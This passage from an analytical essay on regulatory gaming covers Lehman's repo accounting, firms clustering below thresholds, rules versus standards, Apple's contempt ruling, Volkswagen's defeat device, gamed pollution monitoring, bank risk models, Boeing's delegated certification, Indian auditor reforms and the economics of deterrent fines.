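Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, reported in 2010 that Lehman had removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet in this way at the end of the second quarter of 2008, lowering its published leverage ratio from 13.9 to 12.1. Lehman had been unable to find an American law firm that would call the transactions true sales, so it carried them out through its London subsidiary, relying on a London firm's opinion under English law. It did not tell investors about any of this.

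Without deciding whether Lehman had followed the accounting rule correctly, Valukas concluded that there was enough evidence to support claims that its accounts were misleading either way. This suggests that a narrow rule about repos was less useful to investors than the broader duty not to mislead them. In 2011, more than two years after Lehman went bankrupt, the body that sets American accounting standards removed the cash condition, so extra collateral could no longer turn a loan into a sale.

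The trick would have been less useful if banks had been required to report their average daily balance, because Lehman had to look safer only on the last day of the quarter. Under that rule, if the bank in the table kept the transaction open for 10 days in a 90-day quarter, its reported assets would fall by about $5.6 billion instead of $50 billion. It could keep the transaction open for longer, but that would cost more.

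### Why organisations gather just below a threshold

Some rules apply at a set time, such as the end of a quarter, and many others apply only to firms above a set size. Legislatures often exempt small firms because a rule that costs a large battery manufacturer very little per battery could put a small one out of business. This causes problems when a firm that crosses the threshold takes on the whole burden at once.

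Suppose a safety rule applies to manufacturers with 50 or more employees and costs each of them $200,000 a year, while every extra employee adds $10,000 to annual profit. A firm with 49 employees that hires one more gains $10,000 and pays $200,000. It would need to hire 20 people, for a total of 69, to break even. Firms that would otherwise have had between 50 and 68 employees will tend to stay at 49, unless they expect to grow well beyond 69.

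Many obligations in French labour law begin at 50 employees. A 2016 study by the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusually large number of French firms just below that size and a sharp drop just above it. Some American officials and congressional staff similarly kept their pay just below the threshold for lobbying restrictions.

A cluster of firms just below a threshold shows that firms respond to the rule, but it does not show that the rule has failed. If a firm with 49 employees is less dangerous than one with 60, the public loses little safety when the firm stays small, although it may lose jobs and output. The public loses more safety when a firm can get below the threshold without becoming any safer, for example by splitting into two companies that share a factory. A firm that reports 49 employees while employing 60 is different from both because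 it is falsifying the measurement.

Legislators can weaken the incentive to stay below a threshold. They could charge the same firm $10,000 for each employee above 49, up to $200,000, so that hiring the fiftieth would add only $10,000 rather than the full cost. They could also count companies with the same owner as one firm. But whatever a threshold measures may become a poor guide to risk as technology changes. This is a particular worry with AI laws that apply only above a certain amount of computing power.

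### Precise rules and open standards

A legislature could require manufacturers to take reasonable care instead of setting thresholds. This would replace a rule with a standard, whose content a court or regulator settles only after people have acted. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses this choice in economic terms.

Rules cost more to write than standards, but standards cost more to apply, because each firm needs advice on what they require and each dispute needs a judgment. The better choice depends partly on how often the question comes up. If a rule costs $2 million to write and $200 per case to apply, and a standard costs $200,000 to write and $2,000 per case to apply, the rule is cheaper only if there are more than 1,000 cases. A numerical speed limit therefore makes sense for millions of drivers, but a detailed rule for an accident that may never happen would be wasteful.

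Rules can be simpler than standards, although people often assume the opposite. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when it gets its detail. "Drive below 50" is a rule with almost no detail, whereas a court applying a standard of careful driving may consider the weather, the traffic, the state of the brakes and the driver's eyesight.

A rule that is cheaper than a standard can become more expensive once firms find ways around it. Over 5,000 cases, the rule in the example costs $3 million and the standard costs $10.2 million. But if firms avoid the rule in 1,000 of those cases, and each one causes $10,000 of harm, the rule costs the public $13 million in total. The standard is then cheaper, provided that it would have prevented that harm. Standards are harder to plan around because a firm cannot know exactly where a court will draw the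 line.

While officials are writing a rule, a battery manufacturer can exaggerate the cost of a safer design to influence where they draw the line, but once the rule is in force, that claim is no longer a defence. Under a standard that only requires a design to be reasonable, the manufacturer can make the claim again after a fire, and if the court believes it, the cheaper design will look reasonable. Standards make it harder for firms to exploit the wording, but give them another chance to exploit what they know about their own costs.

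### Looking past the form of a transaction

This problem is constant in tax law, because avoiding tax can save a great deal of money and tax statutes are full of precise definitions. One answer is to keep the detailed rules but let courts consider a transaction's purpose.

The classic American case is *Gregory v. Helvering*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1935. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another company. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead she created a new company, had the shares transferred to it, and dissolved it within a few days, so that the shares passed to her. She then sold them. The tax statute allowed a shareholder to receive shares without paying dividend tax as part of a "reorganization", and her steps met the statute's definition of one.

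The court accepted that people may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits, but asked whether Congress had this kind of transaction in mind. The new company had done no business, and nobody had intended it to do any. Its only purpose was to pass the shares to Gregory, so the court held that there had been no real reorganisation and that she owed the tax.

Some countries have put a similar idea into a general anti-avoidance rule, as Canada did in 1988 and the United Kingdom did in 2013. Such a rule typically applies when an arrangement produced a tax advantage, getting that advantage was a main reason for the arrangement, and the arrangement abuses the law that grants the advantage. The last condition protects people who use a tax break as the legislature intended. The British rule is particularly hard to invoke because the tax authority has to show that nobody could reasonably regard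 the arrangement as a reasonable course of action.

The battery regulator could use a similar test on a manufacturer that relabels home batteries as industrial equipment. If the manufacturer changes only the label and still sells the packs to households, the new label's only purpose is to avoid the rule. If it redesigns the packs and sells them to factories, it has moved into another business. The test works less well for cases in between, because a firm can usually find some commercial reason for what it does. A firm may even pay someone to supply the reason, as a judge found in a recent case about Apple's App Store.

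### How Apple complied with a court order

Apple runs the only official app store for the iPhone and usually takes 30 percent of what customers pay for digital goods inside apps. It used to forbid app developers from directing customers to cheaper ways to pay. Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected most of Epic's claims in 2021 but ruled that this ban violated California's unfair competition law. She ordered Apple to stop prohibiting developers from including "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that led to other ways of paying.

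An injunction like this applies to one company, whereas a regulator's rule usually applies to a whole industry. In both cases, though, a company has to obey a text that someone else wrote and can look for gaps in it. Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) reproduces court decisions that describe how Apple looked for such gaps. The decisions are unusually detailed because the judge made Apple hand over internal documents.

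In May 2023 Apple was considering two ways to comply. It could charge no commission on purchases through outside links but tightly restrict what the links looked like and where they appeared. Or it could lift most of the restrictions and charge 27 percent. It decided to combine the commission from the second plan with the restrictions from the first.

Apple's 3-point commission discount on purchases through outside links was less than developers paid to process the payments themselves. If processing costs 4 percent, a developer keeps $69 from a $100 purchase through an outside link, compared with $70 through Apple. Some customers also give up when they have to leave an app, a loss Apple called "breakage". If one in ten does, the developer's average falls to $62.10 per attempted purchase. Apple had calculated that with enough breakage, developers would earn more by staying with its payment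 system.

The restrictions helped cause the breakage. Developers could show the link only once, on a single page away from where customers normally made purchases. They had to choose from five approved templates, and the button could not have an outline or a contrasting background. Links also could not log customers in automatically. Anyone who tapped one saw a full-page warning that they were about to go to an "external website", a phrase Apple's staff had chosen because it "sounds scary".

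The plan took effect in January 2024, and Apple told the court that it had complied. By a hearing that May, it had no evidence that any large developer would use the links on these terms. Apple defended the 27 percent rate with a consultants' report on the value of its services, but it had picked the rate in July 2023 and the report was dated January 2024. The judge called Apple's reliance on the report "a sham". In April 2025 she held Apple in civil contempt, found that one of its executives had lied under oath, and asked federal prosecutors to consider a criminal case. She also banned Apple from charging any commission on purchases outside an app.

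The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, upheld the contempt finding in December 2025. It acknowledged that the text of the injunction "does not address commissions at all", but pointed out that to "prohibit" something can mean to hinder it severely, and agreed that no sensible developer would offer links at a 27 percent commission. It compared Apple to Maryland, which tried in the early nineteenth century to tax a national bank it had no power to ban.

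The appeals court, however, thought that some commissions could comply with the injunction. It reversed the complete ban on commissions because Apple could not end the ban by behaving better, which made it more like a punishment than a way to secure compliance. The court sent the question of a permissible fee back to the trial judge and suggested basing the fee on the costs of handling the links and the technology that they directly use.

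### Should courts enforce the spirit of an order?

The Ninth Circuit relied on an earlier ruling that a party can be in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction without breaking its exact words. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) records that the Court agreed in June 2026 to review that principle and will hear arguments on January 11, 2027. In August, Justice Elena Kagan refused to pause the fee proceedings in the meantime.

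Apple argues that contempt is a serious sanction that nobody should face without explicit notice of what is forbidden. It says that if the injunction had left a gap, the judge could have amended it for the future without condemning what Apple had already done. Apple also says that four other federal appeals courts look only at an order's wording. Epic denied that the courts disagree in this way, according to Crowell's *U.S. Supreme Court Will Consider Challenge to Contempt Order*.

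Epic's main argument is that Apple's approach would lead to "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole", as Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'* reports. The Supreme Court made much the same point in 1949, in a case about a company that had repeatedly broken a federal labour law. If a company could escape contempt because no one had specifically forbidden its latest plan, the court would have to forbid that plan, and the company could then devise another. Apple's new terms had been in effect for more than 15 months before the contempt order. If each new plan lasted that long, a company could keep most of its revenue for years without openly disobeying.

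Both Apple and Epic have attracted support. Levytam (2026) reports in *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* that companies including Spotify and Microsoft have also asked the court to uphold the contempt ruling. The federal government has not taken a side on the outcome, but it questioned in its brief whether violating an order's spirit is enough for contempt, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's Epic arguments* (2026).

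Apple's argument about notice is stronger in general than on these facts. People need notice to work out what they are allowed to do, and the courts found that Apple had studied how its plan would affect developers and chosen it for that effect. Apple can reply that knowing a plan will disappoint a judge is different from knowing that it is illegal. In 2021 the same judge had written that Apple could charge developers a commission even if they stopped using its payment system. The Ninth Circuit said that this passage was about purchases inside apps, but it agreed that Apple could charge something for outside links. Apple could have asked the judge whether 27 percent was too much before charging it.

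A victory for Apple might not overturn the whole ruling, because the Ninth Circuit found that two of the restrictions, on buttons and on other calls to action, broke the exact words of the injunction. It relied more on the injunction's "spirit" for the remaining restrictions. The commission is an intermediate case, because a court could also find a violation by reading "prohibit" broadly. Judges who reject the spirit of an order as a test may therefore still consider its purpose when they interpret its words.

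Regulators can also benefit from a literal reading, as an earlier case shows. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the Interior Department suspended offshore drilling. When a court blocked the suspension, the department issued a similar one, and a trial judge held the department in contempt. As Apple recounts, another appeals court reversed that decision because the new suspension did not violate the injunction as written, even if the department had always intended to restore the old one. Companies that wanted to drill would have benefited if the court had enforced the spirit of the order.

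### Binding principles with rules behind them

The Australian scholar John Braithwaite argued in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that precise rules make the law more predictable for simple, stable activities with little money at stake. When an activity is complicated, fast-changing and very valuable, he thought, firms keep finding gaps in the rules, regulators keep adding rules to close them, and eventually nobody can be sure what the law requires. For such activities he recommended making broad principles binding and using detailed rules to illustrate them.

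Under this approach, the binding duty might be that a home battery must not create an unreasonable risk of fire. The regulator would publish its test for whether a fire spreads, and a pack that passed would normally be acceptable. But a manufacturer that designed a dangerous pack to pass the test could not use the result as a defence. A manufacturer could also skip the test if it had a better way to keep the risk low. If Lehman's binding duty had been to give a fair picture of what it owed, classifying its repos as sales would not have settled whether it had complied.

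Some of the best evidence for Braithwaite's view comes from nursing homes. He and his colleagues compared American inspectors, who had more than 500 detailed federal standards to check, with Australian inspectors, who used 31 broad ones. The Australians were more likely to agree with one another about the same home. Nobody can check 500 standards on every visit, so different American inspectors tended to concentrate on different ones. With only 31, the Australians could consider and discuss them all.

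This result is surprising and useful, but it may not apply to companies like Lehman, which had more legal resources than nursing homes usually do. Broad principles have also failed to stop creative accounting. When McBarnet and Whelan were writing, British company law already required accounts to give a "true and fair view", yet companies still found ways to keep debts off their balance sheets. A principle has little effect if auditors and officials are reluctant to invoke it against a company that can point to a detailed rule in its favour.

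### The case against vague duties

A vague duty can be unfair to people who are trying to obey it and, like a precise rule, may give an advantage to firms with clever lawyers. A small manufacturer may not know whether its battery is "reasonably safe" until after a fire, and may abandon a good design because it can't afford to find out in court. A large manufacturer can hire former regulators to advise it and absorb the cost if their advice is wrong.

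In *Formalism*, Schauer (1988) argues that the wording of a rule can, and sometimes should, limit the people who apply it. A judge who can ignore the words when they produce a bad result can also ignore them when they produce a good one, so a literal reading protects people from officials with poor judgment or bad motives. It also leads to some results that nobody wanted, and critics often use "formalistic" as an insult for judges who follow the words to such results.

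Capture makes this objection more serious, because the official who decides what counts as reasonable may share the industry's outlook or hope to work in it. The American bank regulator helped Citibank by interpreting the existing word "interest" to include late fees, so Congress did not need to change the law. A broader term would have given the regulator even more discretion. Braithwaite's nursing-home evidence does not remove this worry, because inspectors will also agree with one another if every one of them is too lenient.

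Lenient enforcement is also harder for outsiders to detect when the duty is vague. If the law limits the surface temperature of a battery to 60°C and a journalist measures 80°C, the regulator has to explain why it did nothing. If the law requires only reasonable safety, the regulator can reply that it judged the battery reasonably safe. The journalist would need the manufacturer's failure records and cost figures to show that the regulator was wrong.

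## Gaming the test and choosing the inspector

A journalist can check whether a battery meets a 60°C limit on surface temperature, but only if the battery runs the same way during the test as it does in normal use. A manufacturer that knows when and how officials will measure can prepare the battery to pass. If it also chooses the inspector, it may be able to pass without preparing, by picking a lenient one.

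### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

American regulators test a new car's emissions mainly in a laboratory, where its wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. Using a set schedule makes the comparison between cars fair, but it also lets engineers know exactly how their cars will be tested.

Volkswagen exploited that description in its diesel cars from the 2009 model year onwards. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) September 2015 notice of violation, software in the cars monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car on rollers can reach motorway speed without anyone turning the steering wheel, which rarely happens on a road. When the readings matched the official test, the software ran the emissions controls at full strength. In normal driving it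 made them less effective and, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, at up to 40 times the permitted level.

The Clean Air Act bans such software, known as a "defeat device", so Volkswagen was breaking the rule and not just avoiding it. But regulators could have repeated the laboratory test any number of times without finding anything wrong. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that the EPA's checks on cars already in use also missed the software, although nearly half a million cars in the United States had it.

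The researchers who exposed the fraud were not looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, knew that diesel cars in Europe emitted more on the road than in tests. It hoped to use cars sold in the United States to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible (Thiruvengadam, 2019). It awarded a team at West Virginia University about $69,000 for the work (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

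For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on set routes in California. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW X5, averaged at or below the standard, according to CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen's emissions testing defeat device in 2014*.

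Three cars are a very small sample, and hills, hard driving or a broken part can all raise emissions. The BMW's results made the driving conditions a less likely explanation. A broken part should also have raised emissions in the laboratory, but Volkswagen's cars met the standard there. Still, the road tests could not show what the software was doing. The team submitted its report in May 2014, and Volkswagen offered a voluntary recall that December. Its engineers admitted to the defeat device only in September 2015, after the EPA and California's air regulator demanded an explanation. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the company disclosed that three generations of its cars had a setting meant to run only during certification tests.

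Regulators had already encountered similar devices in 1998, when researchers at the same university helped expose them in truck engines made by Caterpillar and Cummins.

### When everyone knows the inspection day

A firm can also prepare for a known test without cheating. For example, an AI developer may tune a model to a public benchmark, and a polluter can prepare for an inspection if the date is published.

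Suppose a factory saves $1,000 a day by leaving its filter off, and an inspector visits one day in six. If the visits are random, each day with the filter off has a one-in-six chance of a fine, so any fine above $6,000 makes it cheaper, on average, to leave the filter on. If the inspector publishes the dates, the factory can run the filter only on those days and avoid the fine, however large it is.

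The EPA has monitored much of America's air on a schedule of this kind. Counties have to keep fine particles below national limits, and a network of more than 1,200 sites measures whether they do. Many sites take a sample only every sixth day, because technicians have to collect and analyse the filters by hand. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 if it operated daily. Each year the EPA publishes a calendar of the next year's monitoring days.

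Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. The satellite estimates the particles in the air from how they scatter and absorb sunlight. Between 2001 and 2013, it detected 1.6 percent less particle pollution near 1,193 monitoring sites on monitored days. The five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another.

Weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle, so it is hard to explain this pattern without the monitoring calendar. Zou also found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors for other pollutants, which mostly followed the same calendar but were not used to enforce any limit. When a site closed, its gap disappeared because pollution rose on the former monitoring days and barely changed on other days. This suggests that somebody had been cutting pollution on monitoring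 days without shifting it to other days.

The average gap of 1.6 percent is small, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. But the monitors were least reliable when a county was most likely to break the rule. The gap exceeded 7 percent when a county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and almost disappeared when the air had been clean.

Individual factories probably did not organise this on their own. The EPA judges whole counties, so one factory gains little by cutting back alone, and most factories do not see last month's readings. Local governments do, and they can lose federal highway money if their air stays too dirty. Zou examined 6,232 public warnings that asked people to drive less or save energy, and found that officials were 10 percent more likely to issue one on a monitoring day. This shows that some officials responded to the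 monitoring schedule, but the difference is only about 100 warnings, which probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Sites that measured every third day had a gap of less than 0.3 percent, which was not statistically significant. More frequent monitoring may remove most of the problem, though Zou found signs that officials could still game the three-day schedule in places far from a daily monitor.

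Organisations that monitor themselves can also avoid a bad reading by not taking one. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether local governments shut down their monitors when they expected dirty air. They compared the shutdowns of more than 1,300 monitors with the governments' own pollution alerts, and found clusters of monitors with suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. Most monitors showed no such pattern, but the results show what can happen when a bad reading harms the body that runs the monitor.

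### Banks that estimate their own risk

Large banks have had even more control over their test results, because regulators let them calculate part of the results themselves. A bank must fund some of its lending with capital, meaning its owners' money, so that the owners bear the first losses. Under the international rules known as Basel II, the basic requirement was

capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

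Riskier loans have higher risk weights. Under the simpler version of the rules, regulators fixed the weights for broad categories of loan. Under the model-based version, a bank used its own model to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year, and a formula turned that estimate into a risk weight. The table shows the formula's results for $100 million of ordinary business loans, assuming that the bank loses 45 percent of what a defaulting borrower owes and that the loans last two and a half years.

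| Estimated chance of default | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 70 percent | $5.6 million |
| 1.0 percent | 92 percent | $7.4 million |
| 1.5 percent | 106 percent | $8.4 million |

Banks usually prefer to fund loans with borrowed money, so they gain from a low estimate of default risk. Supervisors must approve the models, but they cannot easily tell when one underestimates that risk. If a bank with 1,000 borrowers puts the annual chance of default at 1 percent, it expects 10 defaults a year. If the true chance is 1.5 percent, it will have about 15. But a bank with an accurate 1 percent estimate would also have 15 or more defaults about one year in twelve by chance alone, and more often if its borrowers all suffer in the same recession.

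In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) compared loans that German banks assessed with their own models with loans under the older rules. They could do this because the banks adopted the new approach in stages. A working-paper version reported that the models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. If the true rate were 1.5 percent, an error of that size would reduce the capital a bank had to hold against the loans in the table by between $1.1 million and $2.9 million.

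Banks underreported risk more when they had more to gain from doing so. Honest mistakes would not explain that pattern, though they could produce the overall result, since the models were new and default is hard to predict. Banks also charged higher interest on loans under the model-based approach, according to an earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation*. Those loans defaulted more often but had lower risk weights, so loan officers seem to have recognised a risk that the banks' reports to the regulator understated.

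The approach also favoured large banks over small ones. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) argue for simpler rules, such as a limit on a bank's total assets relative to its capital. They conclude that banks have less freedom to exploit their models when supervisors are more distant from the banks, which is consistent with concerns about examiners who work inside a bank.

A simple limit requires as much capital for a safe government bond as for a risky loan, which gives banks a reason to choose the risky loan. It can also be manipulated, as when Lehman Brothers used its repos to improve this kind of ratio.

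### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Regulators without enough staff often rely on delegated oversight, in which the firm, or someone the firm pays, does part of the inspecting. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to certify every new airliner before it can carry passengers, has done this for decades. In 2005 it gave manufacturers more authority to check their own designs. At Boeing, employees called authorized representatives do much of this work and are supposed to represent the FAA, even though Boeing pays them.

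Boeing's 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two external sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push it down, and could do so again after the pilots pulled it back up.

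In October 2018 this happened more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610 before it crashed into the Java Sea. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in a similar way the following March. The two accidents killed all 346 people on board.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months investigating the Boeing 737 MAX and collected about 600,000 pages of records. Its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes several things that Boeing's representatives knew but, as far as the committee could tell, did not pass on to the FAA. Four of them knew about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds.

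In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, emphasising a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed with the plan. In 2015 and 2016 representatives asked colleagues at Boeing whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, and whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. Boeing did not adequately change the design in response, and the 2016 concerns never reached the FAA.

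In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Hours later, it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

The rules allowed some of this silence, because they did not require the representatives to report everything they knew about safety. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a firm that wants an inspector to stay silent has to find a way to reward the inspector. Boeing already paid its representatives' salaries and controlled their careers, so it did not need to offer a separate reward. In a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who replied said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences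 of reporting it.

The FAA's own employees also failed to stop the problem. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that they asked too few questions and that their offices did not share what they knew about MCAS. FAA managers had also overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing over a rudder cable on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey from 2020, 56 percent of staff in the FAA's certification service thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

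The committee called this regulatory capture. The managers' decisions to overrule their experts are the best evidence of it, because the managers knew about the risks and still sided with the company. The missing information is better evidence of concealment, since officials cannot favour a company by ignoring facts they never heard. Boeing later settled with prosecutors over what it had told the FAA.

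Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its judgments therefore call for caution, but many of its facts come from Boeing's own emails and records. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. If so, a larger team of inspectors checking the same requirements might also have approved the aircraft.

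### The case for delegation

Engineers who designed a system usually understand it better than a visiting official. They can also check a routine part as soon as it is ready, while an official may have hundreds of others to check. In March 2019 Dan Elwell, then the acting head of the FAA, told the Senate that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself.

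Delegation has also coincided with a very good safety record. For more than nine years before April 2018, no passenger died in an accident on an American airliner. This is some evidence against the view that delegation is bound to fail. One possible reason it did not fail more often is that a manufacturer loses customers if its aircraft crash, whereas a factory may lose nothing when it pollutes a river.

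The safety record is weaker evidence for the arrangements the FAA introduced in 2005, because airlines were still flying many aircraft whose designs the FAA had approved before then. Better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also improved safety.

A regulator can sensibly delegate routine checks and keep new or dangerous systems for its own staff, but it often relies on the manufacturer to tell it which systems those are. Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical. If it had, the FAA would have scrutinised the system more closely. Boeing also planned to present MCAS as part of an existing system, which shows how a firm can influence what the regulator examines without falsifying any test.

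### What happened when auditors stopped answering to their clients

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence than one disaster of how much the choice of inspector matters. Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an annual report from an outside environmental auditor, who visits three times a year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

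Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Most of the factories made textiles, and visiting a textile factory, taking all the required samples and analysing them would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were apparently saving money by skipping measurements.

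Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial involving 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half continued to hire their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
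- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat checks.

Towards the end of the trial, they also repeated readings at some of the factories that had hired their own auditors. The table shows how far the auditors' reports differed from these checks for airborne particles. It gives the share of readings just below the legal limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it.

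| | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that hired their own auditor | 73 percent | 19 percent |
| Factories with an assigned auditor | 39 percent | 14 percent |

Readings from the repeat checks were much more spread out than the auditors' readings. This rules out the innocent explanation for the cluster just below the limit, which is that factories were aiming for it. At factories that hired their own auditors, 59 percent of the repeat readings were above the limit for particles, compared with 7 percent of the auditors' readings. The auditors also missed many very clean readings, which suggests that some of them were inventing plausible numbers.

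Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the readings from these auditors falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The reforms reduced such false readings by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of the total. Some audit firms worked under both the old and the new rules and reported more pollution under the new ones, so the reforms did not simply attract more honest people.

Factories with assigned auditors then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. Water pollutants fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollutants was too small to be statistically significant. Limiting the influence of readings from a few extremely dirty factories reduces the overall effect to between 0.11 and 0.14.

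The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. A factory only slightly over the limit had less reason to spend money on cleaning up, even after its auditor began reporting accurately. The results also depended on a regulator willing to act. In the year before the trial, about one factory in ten had lost its water or electricity supply as a punishment.

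The trial was too small to test the four changes separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began in the second year, so those payments probably helped. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Randomly assigned auditors still need a fee that covers the cost of accurate readings, and a higher fee will not keep them honest if nobody checks their work.

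India's national government adopted new environmental audit rules in August 2025. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* links them to the Gujarat experiment and notes that they may involve assigning auditors at random. Random assignment would address the problem of industries hiring their own auditors to obtain permits, which research cited in Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) found was common in northern India. But Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

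Even an independently assigned inspector may find another way to profit from the people they inspect. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper on China, studied companies that run air-quality monitoring stations in cities they did not choose. City governments gave these companies related contracts, and air pollution dropped around the time the contracts were signed. After a reform of the system, leaders still eligible for promotion awarded more of these contracts, while those aged 58 or older did not.

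### When having a compliance department counts as complying

Courts and regulators sometimes rely on a firm's internal arrangements without sending an inspector. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this in American employment law, which bans discrimination but leaves the term largely undefined. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Some of these helped employees, but others, which Edelman called symbolic compliance, did little beyond showing that the employer took the law seriously.

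*When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and colleagues, analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to treat the existence of anti-discrimination policies and procedures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, without examining whether they worked. Companies had developed their own idea of compliance, and the courts came to accept it. In 1998 the Supreme Court made some of these procedures more valuable to employers by giving them a defence in certain harassment cases if they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the employer's procedures.

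There is a good argument for courts giving employers some credit for having a complaints procedure. A company that investigates complaints properly can stop harassment long before a court would hear about it, and it has less reason to set up a procedure that courts will ignore. A judge also can't observe what happens in an office every day. But a complaints procedure is weak evidence if nobody has checked how many people use it, what happens to their complaints and whether they suffer for making them.

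In 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives about whether they felt undue pressure, and more than a third of those who replied said they had. A careful company would run such a survey, and Boeing could have cited it as a sign of its commitment to safety. A court or regulator that asked only whether Boeing had surveyed its representatives would not have learned how many reported pressure.

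## Penalties that powerful organisations can afford or outlast

Once a regulator has proved that a firm broke a rule, it still has to impose a penalty that makes the firm wish it had obeyed. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a choice that people make when they expect it to pay. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, a fine deters if

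p × F ≥ G

where p is the chance of punishment, F is the fine and G is what the firm gains from the breach.

Suppose a battery manufacturer can save $300 million by selling packs under a false certificate, and the regulator has a one-in-ten chance of catching and punishing it. The fine would have to be at least $3 billion to cancel the expected gain. Even a $1 billion fine would cost the manufacturer only $100 million on average, leaving it $200 million ahead.

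The government could hire more inspectors instead. If this raised the chance of punishment to one in two, a $600 million fine would be enough. Governments can rarely make a company pay $3 billion, ten times what it gained, even though raising the fine looks cheaper than hiring inspectors because a larger fine takes little more work to collect.

### How a $3 billion fine shrinks

The law itself is an obstacle, because the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* generally limits a company's fine for a felony to $500,000, or to twice what the offender gained or others lost if that is more. If the manufacturer's packs have not yet caused a fire, the limit is $600 million, twice its gain. When F is 2G, Becker's condition becomes p ≥ ½, so a fine of that size deters only firms that have at least an even chance of punishment. If fires cost the victims $1.5 billion, the limit would rise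 to $3 billion, but by then the harm would be five times the gain.

Most large companies also settle, and they expect something in return for giving up a trial. In the table, the manufacturer negotiates a third off the maximum and pays five years after the breach. If it earns 8 percent a year on its money, it needs to set aside only $272 million at the time of the breach to pay the $400 million penalty.

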